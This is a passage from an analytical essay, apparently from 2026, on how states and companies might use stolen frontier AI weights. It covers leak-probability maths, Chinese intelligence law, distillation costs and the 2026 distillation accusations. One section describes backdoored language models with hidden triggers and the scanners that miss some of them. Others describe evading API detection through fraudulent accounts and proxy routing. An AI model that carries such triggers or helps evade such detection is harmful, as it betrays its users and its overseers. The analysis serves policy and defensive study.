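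This is a reason to steal a model, but not to share it. An intelligence service that wants a model for breaking into American networks gains little by giving it to a company, and it risks warning the people whose networks it plans to enter. Also, once a laboratory puts such abilities on sale, the special value of theft shifts to whatever it has not yet released. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, describes Fable 5 as a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the American agencies accuse the Chinese company Moonshot AI of having since used Fable 5's output to train a model.

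Lohn also described strong reasons for China to distrust foreign AI. China's firewall blocks American chatbots. The United States loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025, but the American commerce secretary told the Senate in April that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thinks China's leaders may fear relying on technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis. They may also fear that a foreign model carries its designers' political views, or a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. He pointed to research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger, and to leaked Anthropic code containing a routine meant to poison models built to copy the company's product.

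Stealing the weights would remove only some of these worries. The United States couldn't switch off a copy running in China, and further training can change the political slant of its answers. A hidden trigger is harder to deal with because the thief doesn't know what to look for. The CIA exploited the same weakness when it supplied altered goods to Soviet buyers. A cautious intelligence service might ask a company's engineers to examine the model before anyone relied on it, so distrust of the model could lead the service to share the secret with at least a few outsiders.

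### How quickly a shared secret leaks

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that *n* people know about the theft and that each has a probability *p* of leaking it in any one year, independently of the others. One person stays silent for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). When *p* is small, this is close to

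P(secret survives) ≈ exp(−*pnt*)

If *p* is 0.1 percent and *t* is two years, the chance that the secret survives is 98 percent with 10 people and 37 percent with 500. Under these assumptions, a service could feel fairly safe keeping the model to itself but should expect a large company project to leak.

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *p* from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated *p* from that chance, the number of people involved and the years the secret had lasted. The NSA's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed, gave the lowest figure, about 0.0004 percent a year. Misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory gave the highest,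 about 0.025 percent.

This is the chance that the secret survives two years at each leak rate:

| People who know | *p* = 0.1% | Grimes's highest *p* (0.0245%) | Grimes's lowest *p* (0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 82% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 37% | 78% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | 9% | 96% |

At the lowest rate, secrecy hardly matters to the decision, and even telling the whole industry looks fairly safe. At 0.1 percent, going from 10 people to 500 raises the chance of exposure by 61 percentage points, so sharing is worthwhile only if the state expects to gain more than about three-fifths of the harm exposure would do. At Grimes's highest rate, the increase is 21 points, and the gain needs to exceed only about a fifth of that harm.

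The lowest rate is probably much too low for this purpose. Grimes chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators because he wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would fail even then. For the surveillance case, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing the secret. If only 1,000 knew, his method would give a rate 30 times higher. His method also errs in the other direction, because he could study only secrets that came out, and including groups that kept theirs would lower the estimate. The FBI figure, which assumes 500 people, seems the better starting point for a company project, though nobody has measured the rate for Chinese engineers under threat of prison.

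The rate also probably differs between people. Intelligence officers have training, clearances and careers that depend on silence, while company engineers attend conferences, move to competitors and sometimes emigrate. A state that cared about secrecy would try to keep the number of informed engineers very low, as the Stasi did.

### What the leak calculation leaves out

Grimes's model covers only leaks from the inside, but the laboratory might also find traces of the theft in its own records, or an American agency might find the weights on the recipient's computers. An agency is more likely to find them if a company has them, because a company's network is probably easier to enter than an intelligence service's. According to the Cairo Review, the NSA was reported in June 2026 to be using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

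A product made from the weights could also reveal the theft if the original developer recognised it. This risk doesn't depend on how many people know. Suppose a company tells only 50 people and *p* is 0.1 percent, which gives the secret a 90 percent chance of lasting two years. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of recognising the product, the chance that the secret lasts falls to 63 percent, and telling fewer people can't raise it above 70 percent. A closed state programme avoids this risk because it has no product.

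Leaks are not independent either. One person in a central position, like Vladimir Vetrov at the KGB, may matter more than hundreds who each know a little. A single engineer's story might not convince anyone, especially if the company denied it and the engineer had taken no documents.

Using a two-year period probably overstates the risk of sharing. If a model is valuable for only six months, the company gets most of the benefit as long as the secret lasts that long. Even with 500 people and a leak rate of 0.1 percent, the secret would have a 78 percent chance of lasting six months. The service would still lose its access if the story came out later, but it might have lost that access by then anyway.

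### What Chinese law compels

Foreign officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law as proof that its companies must serve its spies. The law, which took effect on June 28, 2017, was the first public law on Chinese intelligence work. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with that work and to protect any intelligence secrets they know of. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, notes that a draft of the law listed companies by name. The final text refers only to "organisations", a broader word that Carlsson thinks legislators chose to leave nobody out. Another provision lets an intelligence agency require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary" help (China Justice Observer, *China Laws Portal*).

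People disagree about how much the law changed. The China analyst Murray Scot Tanner argued in Lawfare in July 2017 that its duties were open-ended and that it marked a shift from defending against foreign spies to helping Chinese ones. He acknowledged that earlier laws already included several of the powers that had alarmed the press, such as entering restricted premises and examining records. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* judged that the law codified existing practice and added some significant principles. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Canada's intelligence chief interpreted the law as a public statement that the Communist Party expects every company and citizen to help.

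The narrower reading relies on the wording of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), under which the duty to cooperate applies "in accordance with the law". That qualification might let a company refuse an unlawful request. Huawei made a related argument in 2018, when it gave the American telecoms regulator a Chinese law firm's opinion that no law required Huawei to plant back doors in its equipment. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, was also careful in its wording, warning that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist.

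Carlsson probably gives the most useful answer to this dispute, which is that Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse the security services with or without the law, because the courts and the security services answer to the same party. The pressure comes more from power and custom than from the statute. Publishing the obligation may even have hurt China. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argued that it led other countries to look harder at all Chinese companies and citizens.

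Most of this debate is about companies helping the intelligence services. A service that gave a company stolen weights would be helping the company, which Article 7 does not require. But under the law, a service could still require a company to run or examine a stolen model for it, and the engineers who took part would have to protect intelligence secrets. A reluctant company might have little choice, although it could do the work less well.

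### Party influence and military-civil fusion

The Chinese state can influence an AI company in many ways without owning it. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and lists party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, government contracts and control over access to computing power. It argues that Beijing has little need to seize a leading laboratory, and that a takeover could drive away the best researchers, slow the company down and make its managers answer to bureaucrats instead of customers. Beijing would move towards harder control only in exceptional cases, such as if a company with an indispensable model refused guidance or a crisis broke out over Taiwan.

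A state that can steer companies this way can also choose which of them to trust. It could offer weights to a favoured firm along with extra computing power and a government contract, and it could punish that firm if anyone talked. But competitors would notice the firm's sudden improvement and try to hire the people responsible. Favouring one firm would also undercut the competition that made the state's AI industry strong.

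Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, money and skilled people between the civilian economy and the armed forces. In principle, the policy makes it easy for the army to pass a stolen model to a company, or for a company to pass one to the army. It is uncertain how deeply the policy involves the leading AI companies. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) covers an allegation that Chinese military systems now use abilities copied from American models. In June, however, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasted them with American laboratories that work openly with the Pentagon.

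Both could be true, because the army can download a Chinese open-weight model without the company's involvement. If that is mostly how military use works, it is weak evidence of whether the army and the laboratories have the close, secret relationship that passing on stolen weights would require. Nobody has publicly shown that the Ministry of State Security has anything like the Stasi's branch office inside Zeiss at a Chinese AI company.

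### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a state might use a stolen model. Its companies are fictional, and it is not evidence of China's actual plans. In the story, China's leaders decide in mid-2026 that they are falling behind and start to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, the country's strongest AI company. DeepCent's new data centre is in a guarded zone at a nuclear power plant.

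China's hackers believe they can steal a model's weights from OpenBrain, the leading American company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one that they may not be able to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they order the theft of OpenBrain's unreleased model, Agent-2.

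The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the file from each. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. OpenBrain's monitoring system detects the transfer the same morning, and the White House soon concludes that a state was responsible. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because the guarded zone has cut its outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Meanwhile, DeepCent works to get the stolen model running efficiently to speed up research.

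The scenario combines a closed state programme with a trusted company. OpenBrain discovers the theft at once, so China has little secrecy to lose by using the model. China also has a strong reason not to publish the model, which is valuable mainly as a research assistant in its race with the United States. In reality, the Cairo Review reported that China was steering several competing companies and showed no sign of being about to nationalise them.

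AI 2027 includes only one theft of weights, though its writers have since said they could easily have added a second. They left it out mainly because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind by then and had less to gain. One commenter on a draft thought a second theft was the more likely outcome. The prospect of another theft affects how much secrecy matters, because an intelligence service that expects only one chance has little future access to protect and can share the weights more freely.

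Real events have also lagged behind the scenario, moving at roughly 65 percent of its speed as of April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). At that rate, the theft that the scenario places in February 2027 would come in early 2028. But the timing of a real theft would depend more on when a laboratory's defences failed than on this pace.

### What China would probably do

China's choice would probably depend on the reason for the theft. If its intelligence service took an unreleased model for its hacking ability, the service would have good reason to keep it, perhaps sharing it with the army. If the service took a model that could speed up AI research, keeping it would waste most of the model's value. It would make more sense to give the model to a small team at one company, or to a state programme that borrowed the company's engineers and chips.

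Spreading the weights across the industry seems the least likely choice while the theft is secret. It gives up the most secrecy, and companies that already learn from American models through paid access would gain less from the weights of a model they can pay to use. It becomes more plausible once the theft is public, or once the intelligence service has a newer model and no longer cares much about the old one.

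These are guesses about priorities that Chinese officials have never explained in public. A leader who cared mainly about economic growth might weigh the same facts differently from the head of an intelligence service, and the two might disagree about who should decide.

### Russia and other states

Russia has very capable intelligence services and a much weaker AI industry. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies regularly steal algorithms from American companies, but the algorithms are of little use because Russia has no major AI project. Stolen weights would be more useful, since running a finished model is far easier than training one. That favours keeping the model inside the intelligence services for hacking and propaganda. The main Russian developers, Sber and Yandex, have published open-weight models but are well behind the leaders and have trouble buying advanced chips.

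Russia is less able than China to use stolen weights commercially, but exposure would also do it less harm. The United States and Europe have already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so the threat of more is weaker than it would be against a Chinese company with customers around the world. A stolen frontier model would also be a bigger improvement for Sber than for a Chinese company already close to the frontier. An intelligence service that valued its access to American laboratories would still hesitate to share the weights.

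North Korea has skilled hackers but no significant AI company. Its hackers have stolen large sums in cryptocurrency for the government and would probably use a stolen model to steal more. With no significant domestic company to receive the weights, the main risk of wider spread would be a sale or a leak.

France has capable intelligence services with a history of industrial espionage, and a well-known open-weight developer in Mistral, but nothing public suggests that it is trying to steal frontier weights. If American investigators traced a stolen model to Mistral, the discovery could damage an alliance France relies on for its defence. That would hurt France far more than a similar discovery would hurt China or Russia.

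## What could a company do with stolen weights?

A company that received stolen weights could run the model for its own staff, sell a modified version under a new name, use it to train or grade its own models, or study its design. It could do all of these at once, but the uses differ in how many chips they need and how much outsiders would see.

### Running the model in-house

Frontier developers rarely disclose the size of their models, so suppose the stolen one has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would take up one terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, barely enough to hold them, so the company would want at least two to leave room for processing requests.

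AI models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The makers of vLLM, free software for running large models, report a speed of 2,200 tokens per second on each H200 chip for DeepSeek models, one of which has 671 billion parameters. If the stolen model ran at 1,000 tokens per second on each chip, about 230 chips would be enough for 1,000 engineers whose coding agents wrote 20 million tokens a day per engineer. A leading Chinese developer could probably spare that many chips.

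A company would gain most from the stolen weights of an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that makes a laboratory's research five times faster, but a company short of chips would probably get a smaller speedup. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's use of computing power, notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. The stolen model could help a company choose experiments, but the company would still need chips to run them.

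The only outward sign that a company was using stolen weights might be that its models improved faster than its chips seemed to allow, but a talented team could produce the same pattern without them.

### Selling it under a new name

Fine-tuning a model can take much more hardware than running it. To update every parameter, the chips also have to store corrections and running averages, which with a common method brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion parameters would therefore need 16 terabytes, the memory of about 115 H200 chips, before counting any working space. A company could use far fewer chips by training only a small set of added weights, which is often enough to change a model's name, tone and preferred language. Serving the public would cost more than fine-tuning, since a popular product can occupy thousands of chips.

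In return, the company would get a product near the frontier within weeks. Banerjee expects the original developer to respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief's prices, even if the stolen model were unreleased. China's firewall would partly protect a Chinese company at home, where its main competitors are other Chinese companies.

This is also the easiest use to notice, because the original developer could open an account like any other customer and test the product.

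### Using it as a teacher or grader

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, then picking one and repeating. Anyone with the weights can record all these probabilities. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many closed-model APIs don't reveal them.

The standard distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training adjusts the student to make the loss smaller:

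L = Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log [qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)]

Here qₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t in a text, and pₜ(v) is the student's probability for the same token. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities match everywhere. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, using a setting called temperature, so that the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices.

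A developer who has only the teacher's text sees a single token, yₜ, at each position. The loss then reduces to the one used in ordinary fine-tuning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains:

L = −Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

Suppose the teacher gives "rise" a probability of 60 percent, "increase" 30 percent and "fall" 1 percent. With the weights, the student learns in one step that the first two words are nearly interchangeable and the third is unlikely but possible. If it trains on text alone, the student gets only one of the words. Estimating the 1 percent figure to within a tenth of its value would take about 10,000 samples from the same position, and training text rarely repeats a position.

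Both losses, though, push the student towards the same probabilities when averaged over enough text. Full distributions mostly save data and make training steadier, so their advantage should shrink when text is plentiful. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared the two methods on tasks for AI agents and found no clear benefit from full distributions. Students trained on sampled text recovered 84.2 percent of the teacher's advantage on average, compared with 82.0 percent for those trained on full distributions. Training on full distributions also took much more memory.

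*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) found a benefit from using more of the teacher's probabilities, with scores of 84.1 against 82.1 on one test and 60.0 against 57.3 on another. But the weaker method also used them, though only for one token at a time, so the result is weak evidence about training on API text.

The weights also make it easier to train a student on its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer and the teacher computes its own probabilities at every token, including after mistakes the teacher would never have made. Alibaba reported in 2025 that a small Qwen3 model scored 74.4 percent on a mathematics competition after this training, compared with 55.0 percent after learning only from the teacher's answers. Microsoft researchers have since developed a version that needs only the teacher's text, so API customers can use a form of the method without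 the weights.

Chinese developers already have the tools to train their own models from a stolen one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes training a single student model from more than ten of the company's own specialist teacher models. The system can handle teachers with trillions of parameters. DeepSeek trained the student on the teachers' full probability distributions over tokens because estimates that needed fewer resources often made training unstable. Using a stolen teacher would take some extra work, because companies divide text into tokens differently and the two models' probabilities wouldn't line up. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) addresses this problem.

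A company could also use a stolen model as a grader in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes a lot. DeepSeek used V4 itself to grade tasks that are hard to check automatically. A more capable stolen model might catch errors that V4 missed.

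A student model trained with the stolen model's help has its own weights, so it is harder to notice than a renamed copy. Using the stolen model only to grade the student's answers probably leaves the fewest traces, because the student never trains on text the stolen model wrote.

### A worked example

Suppose the company wants 10 billion tokens of training text from its trillion-parameter teacher. This is a realistic amount, since Epoch AI says that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip:

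10,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 1,000 tokens per second = 10,000,000 chip-seconds ≈ 2,800 chip-hours

Sixteen chips would finish in about a week. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be around $8,300.

The speed is the least certain assumption, because it depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and on the length of the text. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured 22,300 output tokens per second on each server of eight older Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,800 per chip. A stolen frontier model might be much slower, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the job would take only 28,000 chip-hours.

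Full distributions would also be hard to store. Saving 100,000 probabilities for each of 10 billion tokens, at two bytes each, would take two petabytes. DeepSeek avoids this by saving a much smaller set of numbers from the teacher's last layer and recalculating the probabilities when it needs them.

Training a large model takes far more chip time than generating the 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 10²⁵ operations in all. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is roughly 6.7 million chip-hours, about 2,400 times as many as generating the 10 billion tokens. The most expensive American runs are larger still. CNAS estimates that they cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and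 $300 million would buy 100 million chip-hours at the same price.

By the same rule, training a student of V4-Pro's size on the teacher's text would take about 2,000 chip-hours. But this only improves a student that has already been through the expensive first stage of training. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. A company that continued training the stolen weights would skip the first stage, which is the largest saving that theft offers.

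### Studying its design

Reading a model's design from its weights takes almost no hardware. According to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online discussion, a stolen weights file would at least list the model's blocks of numbers and their sizes, and would probably give them useful names. An engineer could use this to guess what many of the layers do, then run the model to test the remaining possibilities.

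One participant in the discussion estimated that rebuilding the missing program from the weights alone could take one person from many months to millions of years, depending on how unusual the design was. Developers needed considerable effort to get Google's open model Gemma working properly, even though they had a paper and a faulty version of the code. A more practical answer in the discussion was that thieves who can reach the weights can probably take some of the code too.

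Banerjee thinks the weights would reveal the architecture and little else about how to build the next model. A model trained on its developer's internal research documents might be an exception, because it might repeat some of their contents if asked. Leading Chinese developers already publish their own detailed designs, so they may have less to learn from a rival's architecture than from its training methods. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to trace a design idea to stolen weights, since the company using it could have thought of it independently or heard it from a new employee.

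### Chips, data and software

Chinese companies are short of chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The worked example suggests that the shortage would hardly limit the use of a stolen model as a teacher, but it would matter for serving millions of customers. It would also matter for reinforcement learning, because the student model has to make its own attempts at each task. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, says that generating these attempts accounts for most of the cost and that another model can't do it for the student.

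*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a thief can replicate a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely". But the company would still need its own training data and practice tasks to build a successor. American developers can buy both from specialised suppliers, an industry that CNAS considers underdeveloped in China. Researchers at one Chinese laboratory told the newsletter Interconnect that they had tried local data suppliers and found the quality poor.

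The software may not suit the company's chips either. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran mostly on Google's and Amazon's own chips, not on Nvidia's. A Chinese company would have to adapt such a model to whatever Nvidia or Huawei chips it had. Claude also runs on Nvidia chips, so thieves who took the code for those chips could avoid some of this work.

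Even the original developer can make mistakes when adapting a model to different chips. InfoQ (2025) reports that three overlapping faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One corrupted its output on Google's chips, and another, a hidden bug in the software that translates programs for those chips, affected one model for almost two weeks. Anthropic had the original code and engineers who knew it well. A company working from stolen files might get a model that ran but gave slightly worse answers, and would have no correct version to compare it against.

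A published model is much easier to run. Two widely used free programs supported V4-Pro on Nvidia chips from the moment DeepSeek released it, according to SemiAnalysis.

### How fast stolen weights lose value

A stolen model is most useful while it is better than anything the company could build for itself. That period is roughly:

useful months ≈ company's lag + months stolen before release − months needed to get it working

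The lag is the time the company would normally take to match a newly released frontier model. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and Lohn estimated that Chinese models in general were about six months behind. With a six-month lag and two months of preparation, a model stolen on its release date would be useful for four months. A model stolen three months before release would be useful for seven months, and one stolen three months after release would be useful for one month.

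Chinese developers may be further behind the frontier than benchmarks suggest. Interconnects argues that their approach to these tests makes them look somewhat closer than they are. If so, stolen weights would stay useful to them for longer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers can run a teacher model once on expensive hardware and then train many student models on its saved outputs. A company that did this with stolen weights could keep using the best of the data after its own models had overtaken the teacher. This favours using stolen weights quickly as a teacher over building a long-lived product on them.

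### Planted behaviour

The weights might contain a backdoor activated by a hidden trigger. For example, a coding model could write sound programs for months, then insert a security flaw when its input named a Chinese ministry. This risk may already make China's leaders wary of foreign models.

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for such triggers without being given them in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in Microsoft's tests on backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth of the size assumed here. Missing five poisoned models in 41 is also a poor record if one hidden behaviour could compromise a government network.

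The scanner relies on the model accidentally repeating what it memorised about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random texts from the model related to the backdoor. The study's own method ranked that text second most suspicious, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so an engineer might have noticed it.

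Another way to find the trigger is to examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were tiny by current standards, and the method's top-ranked guess could miss the trigger when the researchers trained a model to hide it.

Removing a backdoor is no easier to guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, although specialised methods have done better. Distillation might not pass on a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the training text would probably never contain that trigger. But a bias that affects many ordinary answers could pass to the student model, a risk that *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language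 Models* (2025) examines.

A laboratory has good reason not to sabotage the model it sells, since its own customers might trigger the sabotage. Leaving a sabotaged decoy file where only a thief would look would be safer. No laboratory is publicly known to have done this, but the possibility might lead a cautious company to keep a stolen model away from sensitive work and use it mainly for tasks whose results it could check.

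### Does paid access already give companies most of this?

API distillation and theft give a company different things:

| | Paid API access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Mainly text | Text and the probability of every token |
| Reasoning | Usually hidden or shortened | Complete |
| Volume | Until the developer closes the accounts | Whatever the company's chips can produce |
| Dangerous subjects | Server filters and trained refusals | Trained refusals only, which fine-tuning can remove |
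| Choice of model | Models on sale | Any model the thieves can reach, released or not |
| Chips | The developer's | The company's own |

Paid access seems quite good for a company that wants to improve its next model. Stolen weights would also give it the model's full probability distributions over tokens, but the advantage of having them seems modest. A few billion tokens of output can be enough, and the developer's chips generate them. Developers try to hide their models' reasoning, which is valuable to a copier, but they haven't fully succeeded. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a flaw that let researchers move OpenAI's reasoning traces from one model to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies they accuse of API distillation have used it to develop models faster and more cheaply.

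A distilled model usually performs worse than the model it was trained to imitate, whereas a copy of the weights performs the same as the original. In Epoch AI's comparison, for example, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a difficult science test, while distilled versions with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent, even though DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage also expects that distillation won't always be enough, such as when the attacker needs the model as it was before its final stages of training.

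If a model is on general sale, a company six months behind could probably get most of its commercial value by training on its text output, without the risks that come with stolen files. This doesn't work for an unreleased model, which has no API to query. It also works much less well for subjects that the server filters block, because the company can't train on answers it never receives.

Developers partly control how large this difference is. If they close suspicious accounts faster, hide their models' reasoning better or sell their strongest models only to selected customers, API distillation becomes less useful and stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A developer that restricts access therefore also needs to protect its weights better.

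## What do the distillation campaigns against American models show?

In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of training on the answers of Claude, GPT and other closed models, then publishing the resulting models for anyone to download. If the accusations are right, this is the closest observed case of abilities passing from closed American models into open Chinese ones. It differs from weight theft because the developers allegedly used the models through online services, with false accounts and resold access. Nobody has publicly accused them of taking weights or of receiving anything from an intelligence service.

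### The accusations of February 2026

DeepSeek was the first company suspected of distilling American models. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

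On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to the US House committee on competition with China. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used "obfuscated third-party routers" to get around its restrictions. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

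Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in more detail that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

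DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training data, and to grade other answers. It also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

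Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other details of the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic published only a description, not the records, but it was in a good position to know who was using its service. Anthropic would have no such records if a company ran stolen weights on its own chips.

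Anthropic had weaker evidence for its claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It could see what the companies asked Claude, but not what they did with the answers or how good their models would have been without them. It also has a commercial interest in the question and has long supported chip export controls, which it says the campaigns help to justify.

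### The government's accusations

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent a memorandum to the heads of government departments. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that he based this on information the government had. A State Department cable, reported by TechRadar, then told American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

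The publicity doesn't seem to have stopped the practice. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That would be more than the other three companies' campaigns combined. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports these figures as Anthropic's allegations, not independently verified counts.

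Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later, Kratsios said the administration had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, using "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

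On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies in Anthropic's February post. It says the six companies took billions of tokens from American models, and it lists the models that several of the companies used and the skills they wanted. MiniMax, for example, allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

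This level of detail suggests that somebody had access to records of the requests, but the agencies don't explain how they know. Some of the lists are also odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek used a group of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The group includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but only after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had already let anyone download.

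The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. They also infer that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing, which goes further than the advisory's wording.

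These four accusations are not all independent either. The agencies drew partly on what companies had already disclosed, and the July and September claims about Kimi K3 may rest on the same information.

### The replies

Moonshot denied distilling Fable 5. After the September advisory, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on Chinese progress in AI and said his government opposed politicising trade and technology, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

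Other critics accept that distillation happens but object to the outrage, because American companies trained their own models on internet text, often without permission. Many of those companies now face copyright lawsuits. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called Anthropic's position "breathtaking" hypocrisy in July. In 2025, Sacks had said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

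Training on another developer's output is also common outside China. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Interconnects, says that American academics and builders of open models used to worry that this broke the API providers' terms. It says the worry faded in 2024 and that nobody had taken action against the smaller developers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the Chinese companies are not doing anything qualitatively different from Western ones.

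Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past explicit restrictions, and that American courts can deal with American companies that infringe copyright. The false accounts seem to be the real difference. But whether the complaint is fair has little bearing on whether the companies did what Anthropic describes. If anything, the accusation is easier to believe because distillation is so common.

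### How much the Chinese models owe to distillation

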